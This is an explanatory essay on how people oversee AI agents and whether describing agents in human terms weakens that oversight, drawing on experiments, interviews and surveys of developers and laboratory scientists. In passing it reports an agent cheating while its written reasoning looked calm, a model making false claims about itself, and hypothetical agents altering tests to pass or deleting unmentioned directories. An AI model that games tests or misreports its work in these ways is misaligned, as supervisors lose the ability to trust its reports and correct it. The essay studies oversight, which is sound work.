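Agents often explain their actions, and a supervisor who thinks of them as having reasons may accept the explanation, which is risky. When the researchers in Anthropic's experiment strengthened the "desperate" pattern, Claude sometimes cheated while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical, so a reader could not have learned from the text what had made the cheating more likely.

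Shevlin gives more general reasons to doubt what models say about themselves. Models learn from human writing, which is full of references to thoughts and feelings, so they would produce statements about their own thoughts and feelings whether or not those statements were true. They also make plainly false claims about themselves. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

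But Dennett's stance relies on behaviour, so a supervisor need not take an agent's word for its reasons. If the agent in the date example says it changed the tests because they were unreliable, the supervisor can treat this as a hypothesis, which predicts that the agent left sound tests alone. If it also changed sound tests whenever they failed, "it is pursuing a pass" predicts its behaviour better than its own explanation does.

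Some of a model's statements are better evidence than others. Smolin and Wilder found that when they asked one of the best models how likely something was, that single answer gave them over 90% of the predictive power they got from all its other answers. Asking a capable agent "How likely is it that this directory has a backup?" may therefore be more informative than asking why it deleted the directory.

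The supervisor should put the question to the same run that did the work. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So a fresh copy of the agent might report a different belief from the one that best explains the deletion.

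### Errors that serve no goal

Some errors may not follow from any goal or belief. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separate a model's errors into bias, which is the same across attempts, and variance, which differs between them. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". How it changes with model size depends on the experiment, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate it. They expect future AI systems to sometimes cause accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

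Attributing a goal to an agent can help a supervisor predict recurring errors, but not which run will go wrong at random. Suppose an agent deletes a needed file in one run out of ten, and repeating the same task reveals no pattern. Looking for a motive would waste the supervisor's time and might produce a convincing story about an accident. Backups and limits on deletion would protect needed files without the supervisor having to identify a motive.

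A supervisor can often tell the two kinds apart by rerunning the task. If the agent alters the tests in nine runs out of ten, it makes sense to ask what its behaviour is directed at, but if it does so only once, there may be nothing more to explain. One striking failure is rarely enough to support attributing a mental state, which is another reason to treat such attributions as hypotheses.

### The nearest direct test

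No published experiment seems to have explained an AI to some people in terms of mental states and to others in terms of mechanisms, then compared how well each group predicted the AI's errors. The results of the closest experiment, in Dreyfuss and Raux's *Human Learning about AI* (2024), favour the advice against anthropomorphism.

Dreyfuss and Raux first tested whether people expect an AI to fail at the same things as humans. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% of 414 school mathematics problems right, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants still lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points for every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem. They lowered it by 6.5 points when predicting another person's chances, so they adjusted for the difference between humans and machines, but not enough.

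In the main comparison, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. For 59 participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers and was described in the active voice. The other 58 read about a neutral "black box" in the passive voice. Everyone made 60 choices and learned after each one whether their pick had solved the problem. They then decided which to use for 20 more problems.

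| Final decision | Human-like AI | "Black box" |
|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems, humans for easy ones (best) | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |

Participants who used the "black box" were better at learning when the AI was the right choice. They learned to tell cases apart and were not just more cautious, which makes this more relevant to oversight than most interface experiments. The result also weakens the argument that experience will correct people's mistaken ideas about a human-like AI, since the participants had 60 chances to learn.

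But the sample was so small that the difference in the rate of best decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 35 percentage points. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make overusing the AI as tempting as possible, and overusing it made little difference to the number of problems solved. Using the AI for all 20 problems would solve about 13 on average, compared with about 14 for the best division.

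The experiment also doesn't show that thinking about an AI's goals is harmful. The name, the typing and the active voice all changed together, and neither group read an explanation of what the AI was aiming at or how it worked. The human-like version encouraged a mistake about ability, the assumption that an AI that beats people at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones. A supervisor could avoid that mistake and still say that an agent is trying to get a pass.

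In a separate experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux found that the same habit can make people trust an AI too little. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations with a mostly accurate parenting chatbot, including two useless answers. Some parents saw mistakes that a reasonable person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which brand to buy. Others saw equally useless but stranger mistakes, such as advice on baby food. When then offered a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first.

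A direct test of explanations would have to give both groups the same information. One group could read "It is pursuing a pass" and the other "training rewarded it for passing tests, so it tends to take any route to a pass". This would be a fair comparison because readers could use either explanation to predict shortcuts they hadn't yet seen. Both groups would also see the altered tests, then predict which of the agent's other runs contained faults.

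Half of each group should also learn after each prediction whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier studies, found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people received both explanations and feedback on outcomes. When people received explanations but no feedback, the pair tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. The re-analysis compared different studies, so the feedback may not be the cause. But the results suggest that an explanation of either kind could mislead supervisors who never find out whether the predictions they based on it came true.

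## Studies of people overseeing agents at work

The experiments so far controlled what people read about an AI, but most were short, and few participants had much to lose by missing an error. Researchers who observe or interview people at work can find out which checks those people make and which they skip. The researchers can't isolate the effect of anthropomorphism, because nobody assigned the workers to see their agents one way or another. But they can show whether speed, volume, missing information or lack of expertise would have been enough to cause a failure without anthropomorphism.

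### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, among biologists and computer scientists who test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on routine laboratory analysis. The scientists write repeatable tasks, run the agents on them and examine the outputs and logs afterwards. The field notes that Passi and Singh cite come from meetings between October and December 2025. Passi and Singh describe three cases in detail, which show how checks can succeed or fail, but they don't measure how often either happens.

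They treat intervention as dependent on their other three conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they saw, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

In one case, auditing after a run caught an error, but only because the team checked the agent's steps as well as its answer. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its answer still counted as correct because that fly's speed happened to be close to the average, which put the answer within the permitted margin.

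Checking only the answer would have failed even if the reviewer had thought of the agent as a calculator, because the number didn't show how the agent had produced it. A reviewer who thought of the agent as a trained biologist might have felt less need to look at its steps, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone on the team thought of it that way.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checks such work by plotting the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is quick, but it depends on knowing how flies walk and can miss small errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift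 every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. Automatically comparing frame numbers would reveal this error even when thinking of the agent as a mere machine would not help.

The team does not watch agents continuously, although Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring. The case therefore provides little evidence about how well people supervise an agent while it runs.

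The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the required output, and a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more because the agent processed more text. The project's supervisor worried that a detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. This concern matters less to a user who only wants a correct analysis, but writing out every step takes away much of the benefit of delegating.

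Interviews with software developers give some evidence against the idea that steering fails because people attribute a mind to the agent. The idea is plausible, since someone who thinks of an agent as a colleague may leave out what any colleague would know. But one developer had learned not to assume shared knowledge, and said that they tell an agent to use Python even when it seems obvious. Another said that the hard part was putting a coherent request into words in the 15 seconds or so they spend on a prompt.

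### Developers' shortcuts

Those interviews come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, argues that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. It draws on the interviews for its claim that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Samir Passi is an author of both papers and of the laboratory report, so the three do not independently confirm each other.

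Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers recruited them through contacts and referrals, and 12 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, but did not watch them work.

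The paper attributes the shortcut about plans to five of the developers. One reads the plan and the result and doesn't care what the agent does in between. Another said following every step would be impractical at the speed they needed to work.

Of all the shortcuts, reading an agent's plan instead of its code best fits the explanation that people treat agents as having minds. A plan reads like a statement of intention, and people usually expect competent colleagues to do what they say they will. But a plan is also much shorter than the code, and a busy person might read it for that reason alone. People also rely on other convenient descriptions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a programmer relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described something the code did not do. A comment has no persona and does not converse,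 though the programmer may still have thought of its source as an author.

Several developers said that reviewing test results is faster than reading code. That saves time whatever they think of the agent. But the agent may also have written the tests, and *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that the tests are then no longer independent evidence. For example, an agent that misreads a date format can write a faulty program and a test that expects the same fault. One of the developers argued that people must therefore review the tests and take full responsibility for them.

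Developers also skimmed code and change summaries, and the volume of output is enough to explain why. When the subject was unfamiliar, they deferred to the agent. One said they usually had to trust the model about software libraries they didn't know. Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". A lack of expertise explains both cases, and the second shows that even a complete review may catch little if the reviewer can't recognise an error.

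Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer said they sometimes check an agent's code more strictly than a person's. Another reads every line, because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works.

Few of the 17 people watched their agents in real time, perhaps because they mostly gave the agents small tasks. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise agents. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, some planned other work, and one said they might watch YouTube. The researchers also analysed online discussions, in which developers said that a good plan lets them leave the agent to work unwatched.

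Careful planning is sensible, but it makes it riskier to rely on the plan instead of watching the agent. If a developer approves a plan to clear temporary files and then turns to something else, nobody will notice if the agent also deletes a directory that the plan didn't mention, and the developer's inattention is enough to explain the loss.

### Approving actions without a close look

A deletion like that may never appear in the code a developer reviews. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked developers separately about reviewing code and about approving an agent's actions. They surveyed users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 responses after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other doubtful ones.

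Of the respondents who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% often approve at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a reliable difference. The share of all respondents who often approve an action this way ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools.

Many developers were careful about the agent's code but not about its actions. If they were careless because they saw the agent as a trustworthy colleague, they would probably have been careless about both. A simpler explanation is that code gives them something concrete to inspect, while a request for permission interrupts them and may show very little. Developers who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line displays of changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without checking. But the survey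 covered delegation, review and risk, not how human the agents seemed. Some respondents may trust an agent's judgement about commands more than its programming.

The amount of work agents produce also affects oversight. About 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 63% found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention after repeated requests. They connect it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about industrial automation, which did not converse with its operators.

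Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who delegate most may simply hear about more incidents, and hearing about them probably doesn't make people careless. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that general awareness about an agent's mind or errors is enough to make people review its actions carefully.

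### Calling the agent a junior colleague

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct workplace evidence about describing AI in human terms. The researchers interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant. Many compared the AI to a junior colleague. One said he trusted it, "but not 100%", and had to check its work himself. Engineers who made this comparison were more likely to describe careful review and less likely to say they accepted suggestions wholesale.

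The engineers' behaviour did not consistently match what they said. Only two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code would let any user edit another user's profile, and the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. Neither of the two engineers whom the paper quotes on the junior-colleague view caught the problem.

Comparing the AI to a junior colleague therefore seems to have affected how engineers described their work more than how they did it. The comparison probably didn't cause the failures, since it encourages checking. Bappy and colleagues attribute the difference between engineers to specific security knowledge and habits of asking about security. The setting may also have mattered, as one engineer said he would not have accepted the same output in his real job. Two successes are too few to show which of these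 mattered most.

People's descriptions of an agent as a partner or a tool are hard to interpret because they vary with expertise. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) found that people who think they know less than an agent tend to treat it as a partner, while those who think they know much more treat it as a tool or, at best, a junior partner. Experts also find more errors, so people who call an agent a partner could catch fewer errors even if the description had no effect.

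Suppose that 50 expert reviewers each catch 70% of errors and 50 novices each catch 40%, whatever they call the agent. If 40 of the experts and 10 of the novices call it a tool, and the rest call it a partner, the averages are:

tool: (40 × 70% + 10 × 40%) ÷ 50 = 64%

partner: (10 × 70% + 40 × 40%) ÷ 50 = 46%

A survey that ignored expertise would find an 18-point gap and might blame it on anthropomorphism.

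### What technology workers said about humanlike AI

Few workplace studies address human-likeness directly. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held seven online focus groups with 30 US technology workers in October and November 2023. The participants included engineers, designers, product managers, writers, policy analysts and communications staff.

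The researchers identified six hazards in participants' comments: extra work, misplaced trust, convincing fakes, worse user experience and human contact, unequal knowledge of AI, and the replacement of workers. Concerns varied by job. For example, policy analysts made 27 of the 35 comments about fraud and abuse, while writers and communications staff talked most about factual errors.

When participants explained why AI seemed human, they mostly mentioned its manner and output, such as back-and-forth conversation, apologies and jokes. One mentioned its comma errors, because people make the same ones. A few gave reasons beyond manner and output, including a communications worker who said the AI seemed to have an idea of right and wrong.

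The participants had little guidance on managing the hazards, so they improvised. An engineer still used the programming forum Stack Overflow for almost all error tracking because he trusted it more. A communications worker relied on her company's quality-control team. One policy analyst rewrote internal procedures almost weekly to keep up with new tools. Another participant had joined a company where staff were writing website text with ChatGPT without any rules.

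Two comments concern catching errors. A content manager said that errors are harder to notice when a system "answers like a person". An engineer described a wrong Linux command that would have been dangerous to run, and called the human aspect of AI misleading. Both blamed human-likeness, but fluent writing can hide an error even from a reader who doesn't think the system has a mind. Noticing errors also depends on expertise. The content manager's example was a suggested article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that those filters have to be replaced.

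Díaz and colleagues argue that an organisation can't act on anthropomorphism directly, because it is a psychological process, and should instead change particular features, capabilities or rules of use. This argument would count against simply telling users not to anthropomorphise, but the focus groups didn't test it. The moderators raised human-likeness and asked whether it brought new risks, so the participants might not have brought it up themselves. The discussions were also mostly about chatbots, in a year when few people had an agent to supervise.

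### What a workplace trial would have to log

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to measure oversight at work. An employer could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many reviewers catch. It could also record whether review time grows with the complexity of the work, whether people overrule the agent less often as they tire, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. These measures would show that oversight was failing, but not why. To separate the causes, a trial would also have to log the conditions of each review:

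| Possible cause | What to log | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing a mind | Ratings of what the agent knows, intends and feels | A message that lowers the ratings also improves error detection, with workload and information unchanged |
| Speed and volume | Requests per hour, size of each change, seconds spent on it | Reviewers miss more as the queue grows, whatever they think of the agent |
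| Missing information | What the screen showed, what the reviewer opened, whether the agent's summary matched the raw log | Reviewers miss faults that the summary left out, and catch them when they see the raw commands |
| Lack of expertise | Experience with the language or subject, and a test on similar work without AI | Reviewers miss the same kinds of error in work by people |

Logging alone would not remove confounding, so the trial should randomise what it can. Half the reviewers could read a notice that the agent has no mind, and the other half an equally long notice about something else. Each reviewer could then have a short queue in some weeks and a long one in others. Reviewers could also see only the agent's summary in some weeks, and the raw commands as well in others. The employer can't randomise expertise, but it could give every reviewer some work in a familiar programming language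 and some in an unfamiliar one. Since laboratory experiments suggest that a notice may help less when people are distracted, the researchers should compare the notice's effect when queues are short with its effect when they are long.

Researchers should not infer what reviewers believe about an agent from how often they approve its commands. A reviewer may approve a command because they trust the agent, because 30 more requests are waiting or because they don't understand the command, and the approval rate would be the same in each case. Researchers should also record false alarms.

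Such a trial would take time, because planted errors have to be rare for the work to feel normal. If a reviewer sees 200 actions a day and two contain planted errors, they would see 40 planted errors in a month of 20 working days. If they caught half of those, their true catch rate could be estimated only to within about 15 percentage points either way. The trial would therefore need many reviewers, and it would have to run the planted actions on copies of files so that a missed deletion did no harm.

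The logs would also be a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers used them to judge performance, reviewers might leave requests open longer to appear thorough, or flag sound work to avoid missing a planted error. The researchers could reduce this risk by withholding individual results from managers and telling reviewers this before the trial.
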